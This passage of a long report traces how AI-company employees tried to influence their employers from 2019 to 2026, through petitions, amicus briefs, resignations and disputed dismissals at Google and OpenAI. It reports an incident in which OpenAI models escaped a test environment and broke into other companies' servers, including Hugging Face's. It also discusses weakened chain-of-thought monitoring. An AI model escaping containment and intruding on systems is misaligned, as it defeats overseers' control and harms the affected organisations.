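Nobody has publicly identified a report through any of these channels that changed what an AI company did. The best-known report to a regulator, the 2024 complaint to the SEC, concerned OpenAI's contracts and came after the company had withdrawn the disputed clause. OpenAI's researchers raised the security concerns that delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but no evidence has emerged that they used the Integrity Line or needed legal protection.

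The public might never learn of a successful anonymous report. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and a company that fixes a problem has little reason to reveal who found it. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports reviewed, but only with anonymised and aggregated information. The summary may show how many people are using the law, but not whether any company changed what it was doing.

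Even if an employee is legally protected when she warns about a dangerous model, the company may still release it. LawAI found that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state's emergency services office, which receives incident reports, lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) still listed how to sort information about AI incidents among the choices California faced in putting the law into practice.

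## Appeals to courts, lawmakers and the public, 2025 to 2026

Employees who cannot persuade their managers can turn to someone with power over the company. A judge can forbid a decision, a regulator can withhold approval, and lawmakers can change the rules for every company. In the inequality N × C + R > V, an official who can block a plan reduces V, the plan's value to the company, to almost nothing, even if few employees object. Public anger is weaker because it only raises R, the damage to the company's reputation.

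It is harder to tell how much credit staff deserve when they appeal to courts, lawmakers or the public, because they have to persuade those outsiders, who then have to change what the company does. In 2025, for instance, two attorneys general clearly influenced OpenAI's plans, but they may not have needed former employees to persuade them.

### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would own shares in the new corporation and run charitable programmes. Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose.

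On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Rosie Campbell, asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit against the company to accept an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025). The group accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it. Some of them might have risked their equity by saying so a year earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quoted their main argument, that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it gave up its controlling role.

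The judge refused the brief. The former employees had first-hand knowledge of OpenAI, but she was deciding whether parts of Musk's case should go ahead, and found that their factual assertions did not help her with the legal questions. The court had earlier accepted briefs from Delaware's attorney general and from Encode Justice, an advocacy group. Campbell testified at the 2026 trial, but the jury sided with OpenAI.

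Later in April 2025, former employees and prominent academics signed an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Fortune reported that the signers included Lessig, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI platform Hugging Face, and that they also sent the letter to OpenAI's nonprofit board. Either attorney general could have sued to block the change, because attorneys general supervise charities and OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California.

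On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, removing the old limits on investors' profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the new corporation's directors. It received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The attorneys general also obtained the safety terms that strengthened Zico Kolter's committee.

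OpenAI conceded nonprofit control but still got a more conventional company that could raise money more easily. The attorneys general were the main cause of the concession. They had the power to stop the plan, and Taylor named them when he explained the decision. Former employees were at most one of several other influences. They had asked for nonprofit control less than a month before OpenAI conceded it, and they had told officials things about the company that few outsiders could. But Delaware's attorney general had been reviewing the plan for months before the former employees filed anything, and Musk and several charities were making the same argument. The final terms date only from October 2025.

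### "Pacing the Frontier"

In June 2026 Anthropic published a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. They argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, and warned that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors. Quartz reported that Clark told CNN he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems.

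On 28 July, a week after that disclosure, employees of several AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition kept companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

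Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask any company to do so now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that they did not want a pause. The missing tools include ways to check that a rival has slowed down. Without such checks, a company that keeps its promise to slow down can fall behind one that breaks its promise.

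akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatories on the day it appeared. It had 1,134 entries, of which 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,386 by 19 September. Ilya Sutskever and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, were among those who joined after the first days.

An unusual number of senior managers signed, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He added that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest".

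The statement is hard to describe as staff dissent, meaning opposition to a decision of one's own company. Company leaders signed it and helped to write it, and the signers named no decision they wanted their employers to change. Anthropic's management had asked for much the same thing eight weeks earlier. Most signers were supporting a policy that their employers already favoured or at least tolerated.

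On the first day, 267 of the signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, which few people would do if they were sure their managers approved. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to slow down together to survive. These comments were stronger than the text everyone signed, and a company that endorsed the text had not agreed to them.

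Managers' support may also have affected who signed. At OpenAI, 93 people had signed "We Will Not Be Divided" two days after it appeared, and 330 signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. At Google, the number fell from 573 to 191. The comparison is rough because the two texts dealt with different subjects and circulated differently. Still, more OpenAI staff signed when they were not opposing a contract that their chief executive was negotiating.

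The US government has since moved a little in the direction the signers wanted. It took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Neither measure provides a way to pace AI development across countries. The July incident and the companies' own lobbying could also explain both measures, and nobody has produced a record connecting them to the staff statement.

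### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was among the first signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the companies were racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives", as Nolan reported. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Coxon had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, according to PBS.

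Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Critics of AI companies often suspect that warnings about all-powerful AI also serve to advertise it, and leaving when he did made Coxon harder to suspect of this. Unlike Kokotajlo, who had been prepared to lose equity he had already earned, Coxon gave up equity that had not yet vested. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so staying two more months could have been worth a great deal to him.

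His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so fewer people than that read it, but no earlier protest by an AI employee is known to have spread as widely.

Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic helped make Coxon's resignation news. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause human extinction within a few years. A company's claim that a departing researcher is disgruntled is much less convincing when its own specialists publicly agree with him and keep their jobs.

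Their agreement is strong evidence for what Coxon said about the beliefs of people in the industry, but weaker evidence that those beliefs are right. Alignment researchers often chose the subject because they were already worried, so their opinions may not be typical even of Anthropic's employees.

A senior Democrat in Congress, who asked not to be named, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. The lawmaker added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed a slowdown that same week, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Lawmakers can hardly test a forecast of extinction by 2030 beforehand, so they are left to judge the people who make it. Coxon's willingness to give up money helps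 show that he was sincere, but not that he was right.

### What Congress did

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post. Their proposals varied widely:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut down an AI system.
- Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democrat, promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
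- Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, proposed a select committee on AI with members from both parties.
- Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted Congress to hold a special session.

Republican leaders controlled both chambers of Congress and showed no sign of hurrying. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about taking up AI in 2027 if they won a majority. Moran himself urged caution and said AI needed to flourish.

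Congress has not passed a law regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, reports that members had put forward three major proposals by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, is the closest to what the July signers wanted because it would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

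Coxon's resignation probably made AI a higher priority for some members of Congress, since they mentioned it by name or responded within hours. But Lieu and others had been working on AI bills long before. Appealing to Congress is also a slow way for an employee to change a particular company. Even a successful bill can take years, and Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing new models every few months.

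### The September statements

Amodei acted before Congress did. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, he published an essay calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Parekh reported that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed with him by that night.

Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and companies would then agree on common limits, and finally those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, but the other two depended on others.

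The timing suggests that Coxon had some effect. Amodei published a plan four days after his own staff said publicly that the company lacked one. He also took his slogan from the July statement, which his essay linked to. But Amodei had signed that statement himself, so the shared wording could mean that he and his staff already agreed.

He gave two other reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that the July incident had convinced him that a more capable group of misaligned AI agents could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. Both fit what Anthropic had been saying since June. Altman had also told reporters in July that the industry needed to pace itself, and had discussed this with White House officials. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), published two days before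 Coxon resigned, quoted a passage in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

Coxon may have made Amodei publish sooner or write more forcefully, but no draft or internal message has emerged to show it. His resignation came before the September statements, but the public evidence doesn't show that it caused them. There is much stronger evidence that the July incident did, because Amodei named it.

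Some critics doubted that a chief executive should lead an effort to slow the AI race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leading company has a commercial reason to favor a slowdown that applies to everybody, because its rivals would find it harder to catch up. This may also explain Amodei's essay, but it does not explain why companies behind Anthropic agreed so quickly.

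### Embedded assessors

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company wanted the public to be able to hold it accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators could examine that information and publish their conclusions. They should not own shares in the company they evaluate, so that they are free of one of the pressures that can keep employees quiet.

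METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, on narrower terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a report that Anthropic supplied when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. With the new access, METR saw much more but could publish only part of it. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

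Readers of METR's assessment therefore face much the same problem as people listening to a former employee bound by a confidentiality agreement. But unlike the former employee, METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where redactions had affected them.

OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

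These agreements resemble part of what the right-to-warn signers wanted in 2024, an independent organisation with enough expertise to judge technical concerns. But the signers wanted employees to be able to report danger to that organisation. The assessors mainly examine models and safety practices, and the companies decide which assessors to let in.

The agreements are at most procedural concessions. The main evidence that staff influenced them is the order of events. Employees had called for oversight and better tools in July, Amodei made his commitment just after Coxon resigned, and the agreements followed. But METR's earlier work with Anthropic, the July incident and the White House accord could also explain the agreements. OpenAI was probably influenced more by its closest rival's example than by anything its own staff had said in public. Nobody has shown that either company would have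 refused to admit assessors without pressure from employees.

### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models towards projects such as alignment.

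As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters who modelled the effect on AI progress found it much smaller. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

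| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait, kept up for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Longer wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland, 60 days for Gould and Bostock) | About 2 months later, and 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

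The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic keeps doing research in the meantime. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect, but even a one-week effect would be only a sixth of the announced delay. The waiting period is also somewhat less effective because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Suppose a new model would let a laboratory work 50% faster. If the laboratory waits 14 days to use it, it does 14 days' worth of work at the old speed when it could have done 21. With the new model, it then makes up the missing seven days' worth in just under five days. One wait therefore sets the laboratory back about five days, but this happens again with each new model.

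In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that the 14-day wait was so short it nearly left him speechless. He compared the industry to a car driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had acted "proactively". Even if that is true, staff opinion may have played a part. Staff pressure preceded the delay, but the public record contains little evidence that it caused it. Nobody on the staff is known to have asked for the delay, and Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September. Lotz (2026) observed in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Lawmakers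 were preparing new bills at the time.

Employees may also have had a less visible influence through recruitment. Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Once a few had done so, he said, the other companies almost always took more interest in the practice. If he is right, researchers can change what companies do by choosing where to work, and a company may adopt a precaution to attract people who have never signed a petition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but objected that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whichever practices they think it wants praised, which would mislead its rivals about what researchers value.

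Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed a break anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover to race ahead. That person would have to be willing to risk their job and would need evidence they were free to share.

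## Dismissals and limits on internal discussion

A company can make staff less willing to risk their jobs by speaking out, whether or not it means to. It can dismiss people who object, set rules on speaking so vague or so strict that others stay quiet, and close the places where employees find out that colleagues agree with them.

Dismissals and limits on internal discussion can silence many more people than they directly affect. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described crowds in which each person joins in only after enough others have. Suppose 100 employees are considering a petition. One will sign alone, another will sign once there is one signature, a third once there are two, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All 100 sign. If the company has already dismissed the second person, the third sees only one signature and doesn't sign, so the petition stops there, although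 nobody has changed their mind. Closing the mailing list where employees would have seen the signatures has the same effect.

Real workforces are less orderly, and a dismissal can also anger employees who would otherwise have stayed out of the dispute. Google's management has faced both reactions.

### Google after the walkout

In April 2019 two organisers of the November 2018 walkout, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliating against them. Whittaker said managers had told her to give up her outside work on AI ethics, and Stapleton said they had demoted her. Google denied retaliating, and both women left within months.

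In August 2019 Google also published guidelines that discouraged political arguments during working time. In November it made its regular all-staff meetings monthly and limited them to business matters, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, complained that people kept leaking what was said there. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Project Maven, told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that Google had also closed its internal social network and many mailing lists. She believed the company had learned from Maven to crack down on internal communication.

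She had left over Maven itself, so she probably learned some of this from former colleagues. Some closures may also have had ordinary reasons. Google shut the public version of its social network, Google+, in 2019 because few people used it and it had security flaws.

On 25 November 2019 Google dismissed four employees: Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. Rivers had helped with a petition against working for the US border agency, and Berland had protested against YouTube's handling of hate speech. Google accused the four of repeatedly breaking its data security rules by searching for and sharing colleagues' documents and calendars. They replied that Google's culture had always encouraged staff to look at each other's work, and that the company was punishing them for organising.

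In December Google also dismissed Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer. Google had hired a consultancy known for opposing unions, and Spiers had written a browser notice that told colleagues about their right to organise when they visited the consultancy's website. Google said she had misused a security tool.

The National Labor Relations Board protects the right of American private-sector workers to act together over pay and working conditions. On 2 December 2020, its officials issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully monitoring and questioning employees and of unlawfully dismissing Berland and Spiers. In 2021 they said Google had arguably also broken the law by dismissing the other three. The board has made no publicly known final ruling on the dismissals. Even if the five had won, the process would have done little to reassure a colleague thinking of organising, because the first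 formal accusation took a year.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

On the day of that complaint, Google ended the employment of Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru was known for research showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In 2020 she, Mitchell and other Google colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with researchers including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington.

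The paper was about large language models, which Google already used in its search engine. The researchers argued that training ever larger models took a great deal of money and energy, and that poor communities would suffer most from the resulting climate change while benefiting least from the models. They cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person.

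They also argued that a huge collection of text from the internet does not represent everyone. OpenAI had built GPT-2's training data from pages linked by users of the forum Reddit, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Such a collection is also too large for anyone to document properly, so its builders may not know which prejudices it contains.

"Stochastic" in the title means involving chance, and the researchers thought a language model joined words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. People would still read meaning into its fluent text, so the text could mislead them, and someone could use the model to produce propaganda cheaply. The paper recommended weighing these risks before building a model, spending more on choosing and documenting data, and exploring research that did not depend on model size.

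Google's internal reviewers approved the paper in October, a day after receiving it. In November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, explained to staff in writing that reviewers needed two weeks and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Other Google researchers disputed his account of the review process. Nicolas Le Roux wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review.

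Dean's scientific objection had some substance. In 2021 he and several colleagues calculated that the estimate of 284 tonnes was 88 times too high, partly because it was based on a misunderstanding of how Google ran the search for a good model design. But the estimate came from earlier published research, and researchers usually correct disputed figures. Correcting this one would not have affected the arguments about data and meaning.

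### Dismissed, or resigned

Gebru wrote that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had criticised it and how they had reached their decision. Otherwise she would finish her work and agree a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women in Google's research division and their allies, condemning the company's treatment of her and its record on diversity. She advised colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference.

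On 2 December Kacholia replied that Google could not meet the conditions and was accepting Gebru's resignation immediately. She said parts of the email to the group were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Dean told staff the company respected Gebru's decision to resign. Gebru said she had not resigned and Google had fired her over the email. The two sides disagree about whether her offer to discuss a leaving date amounted to a resignation, but neither disputes that she set conditions for staying or that Google chose the day she left.

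Almost 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 academics and other supporters signed a protest letter demanding that Google explain how it had judged the paper and commit firmly to research integrity and academic freedom. Members of the Ethical AI team later asked Google to offer Gebru her job back at a higher level. In Granovetter's terms, removing one well-known person had made thousands of others more willing to sign.

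A week after Gebru left, Pichai apologised that her departure had made some people doubt their place at Google, but he did not call it a mistake. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her account. Axios reported that she had been using a script to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. On 19 February Google dismissed her, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and had copied confidential business documents and colleagues' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal.

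Both may be right about what happened. Copying internal files can break a security rule even if the purpose is to collect evidence of mistreatment. A company can also be quicker to enforce a real rule against someone who is causing it trouble. Google did not publish evidence that would help outsiders judge whether it would have dismissed another manager for the same conduct.

### What Google changed, and who left

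On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google said it would link its vice-presidents' pay partly to diversity goals, spend more on retaining staff, and bring in specialists to handle sensitive departures. It had also finished an internal inquiry into Gebru's exit but kept the findings private. Reuters had reported in December that Google had added an extra review for "sensitive topics", and that managers had asked one group of researchers to strike a more positive tone. The week after Mitchell's dismissal, managers told researchers that they would revise the review process by the middle of the year, with a questionnaire to identify risky projects early.

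These concessions were procedural, since Google did not reinstate Gebru or give researchers the right to publish over its objections. Academics and members of Congress had also demanded answers, so staff pressure was one of several causes. Google disclosed too little about its reviews for outsiders to tell how long the changes lasted.

David Baker, an engineering director who had worked at Google for 16 years, and Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, resigned over Gebru's treatment. Samy Bengio, her former manager, who had publicly supported her, announced in April that he was leaving. Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, two members of the Ethical AI team, left in early 2022 to join the research institute Gebru had founded, and by then Google had lost most of the people best placed to write another paper like hers.

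Google could not suppress the paper it had objected to. Bender and her colleagues published it in March 2021, with a note that some of its seven authors had removed their names because their employer required it. Mitchell used the pseudonym Shmargaret Shmitchell. Researchers have since cited the paper thousands of times, and the dispute probably brought it many more readers than a conference paper normally gets.

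### The Project Nimbus sit-ins

Google responded more harshly in April 2024, when employees occupied offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, to demand that the company leave Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The Sunnyvale protesters sat in the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and had dismissed about 50 within a week.

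Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption inside its buildings. The group behind the protest replied that some of those dismissed had only been watching. Pichai told staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

The dismissed workers complained to the labour board that Google had punished them for acting together over their working conditions. No ruling in their favour is publicly known. Their case is harder than that of the organisers dismissed in 2019, because an employer can usually forbid staff to occupy an executive's office, and because it is unclear how far American labour law protects protests about an employer's customer. Google dismissed about 50 people, fewer than one in 3,000 of its workforce, so it lost very little. Its other employees learned that they could lose their jobs for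 joining a sit-in.

Employees continued to object after the protest. A month later, nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed their letter about military customers. But they chose to object privately, and Google kept the contract.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI had dismissed staff in disputed circumstances before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said the company had told him that his memo to the board about weak security was a major reason for his firing, which OpenAI denied. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed plans to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reported in *OpenAI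 Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied.

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety and alignment. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's escaped models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

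All three had helped start a research paper on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers can read this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful, but a new design may leave less of it readable. On 1 September The Information published an article about such a design in OpenAI's Astra model. According to Free Press Journal's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source.

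OpenAI's security staff called the three researchers to meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The company suspected them of passing details of its models' design to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It found that their chats with him used disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time. People use that setting for ordinary privacy as well as for concealment, and neither side can use deleted messages to prove what they contained.

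News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. The first reports, including *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), described an allegation that the three had given confidential information to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said only that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work required. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not name them or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

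The researchers gave these replies on 8 October.

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, he said, and he had tried to follow policies that the company was still drawing up during the investigation.
- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access to the account for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. By her account, she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
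- Balesni said OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests as a company. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models open to monitoring. He said that he had kept his managers informed, had discussed the work with executives and board members, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

They deny being the source of The Information's article, which they say damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. Balesni acknowledges sharing edited material, so part of the dispute may be about who decides whether an edited document still contains confidential information.

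OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, CBS News reported. The researchers dispute that the policies were clear.

### Three recommendations, and what followed

The three addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that advise on safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, recommended that the company:

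1. keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access;
2. preserve its ability to monitor its most capable models, and not go ahead with developments that reduce it further while safety depends on it;
3. publicly support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations, and set out clearly how employees may work with them.

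OpenAI has since acted in line with the letter's first recommendation, naming METR among its embedded assessors in mid-November. Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access on 12 September, before the dismissals, so the letter cannot have prompted that promise, though it may have made breaking it more embarrassing. OpenAI is not known to have accepted the other two recommendations, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly shared the worry that models were becoming harder to monitor.

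On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that they sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. As members of the minority party, they could not easily force the company to answer.

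The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives had replied that testing needed to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, staff reported the weakness early through the normal channels, and the company overruled them. The lawmakers said OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered a previous letter from Casar in August.

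### Google and OpenAI compared

| | Google, 2020 to 2021 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds the company gave | Gebru had resigned, and her email was unfit for a manager; Mitchell had copied confidential files | All three had broken rules on sensitive information |
| What the researchers said | Google fired Gebru over her email, after a dispute about research; Mitchell had been raising concerns about discrimination | They had acted within their jobs and the rules of the time |
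| Evidence the public could see | The paper and several of the emails about Gebru; no files in Mitchell's case | The researchers' letter and posts; no specific evidence from OpenAI |
| What colleagues did | Almost 2,700 signed a protest, and several resigned | They argued about the dismissals internally; no petition on a similar scale is known |

Gebru's supporters could read the paper and decide whether it deserved to be withdrawn. Colleagues of the three OpenAI researchers could not judge their case in the same way, because the disputed material concerned unreleased models and OpenAI had not said which rules the three broke. No large petition followed. Some colleagues may have believed the company. Others may have doubted it but had too little information to organise a protest, or feared drawing attention to their own conversations with outsiders.

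Korbak and colleagues thought that fear was already spreading. They wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess where the line was. Wang warned Forlini's readers more bluntly that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. The three have an obvious interest in describing their dismissals as a threat to others, but the mechanism they describe does not depend on OpenAI's motive. An employee who knows that she may discuss test results but not model designs can speak freely about the results. If she is unsure which is which, her safest choice is to discuss neither.

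### What engineers feel able to raise

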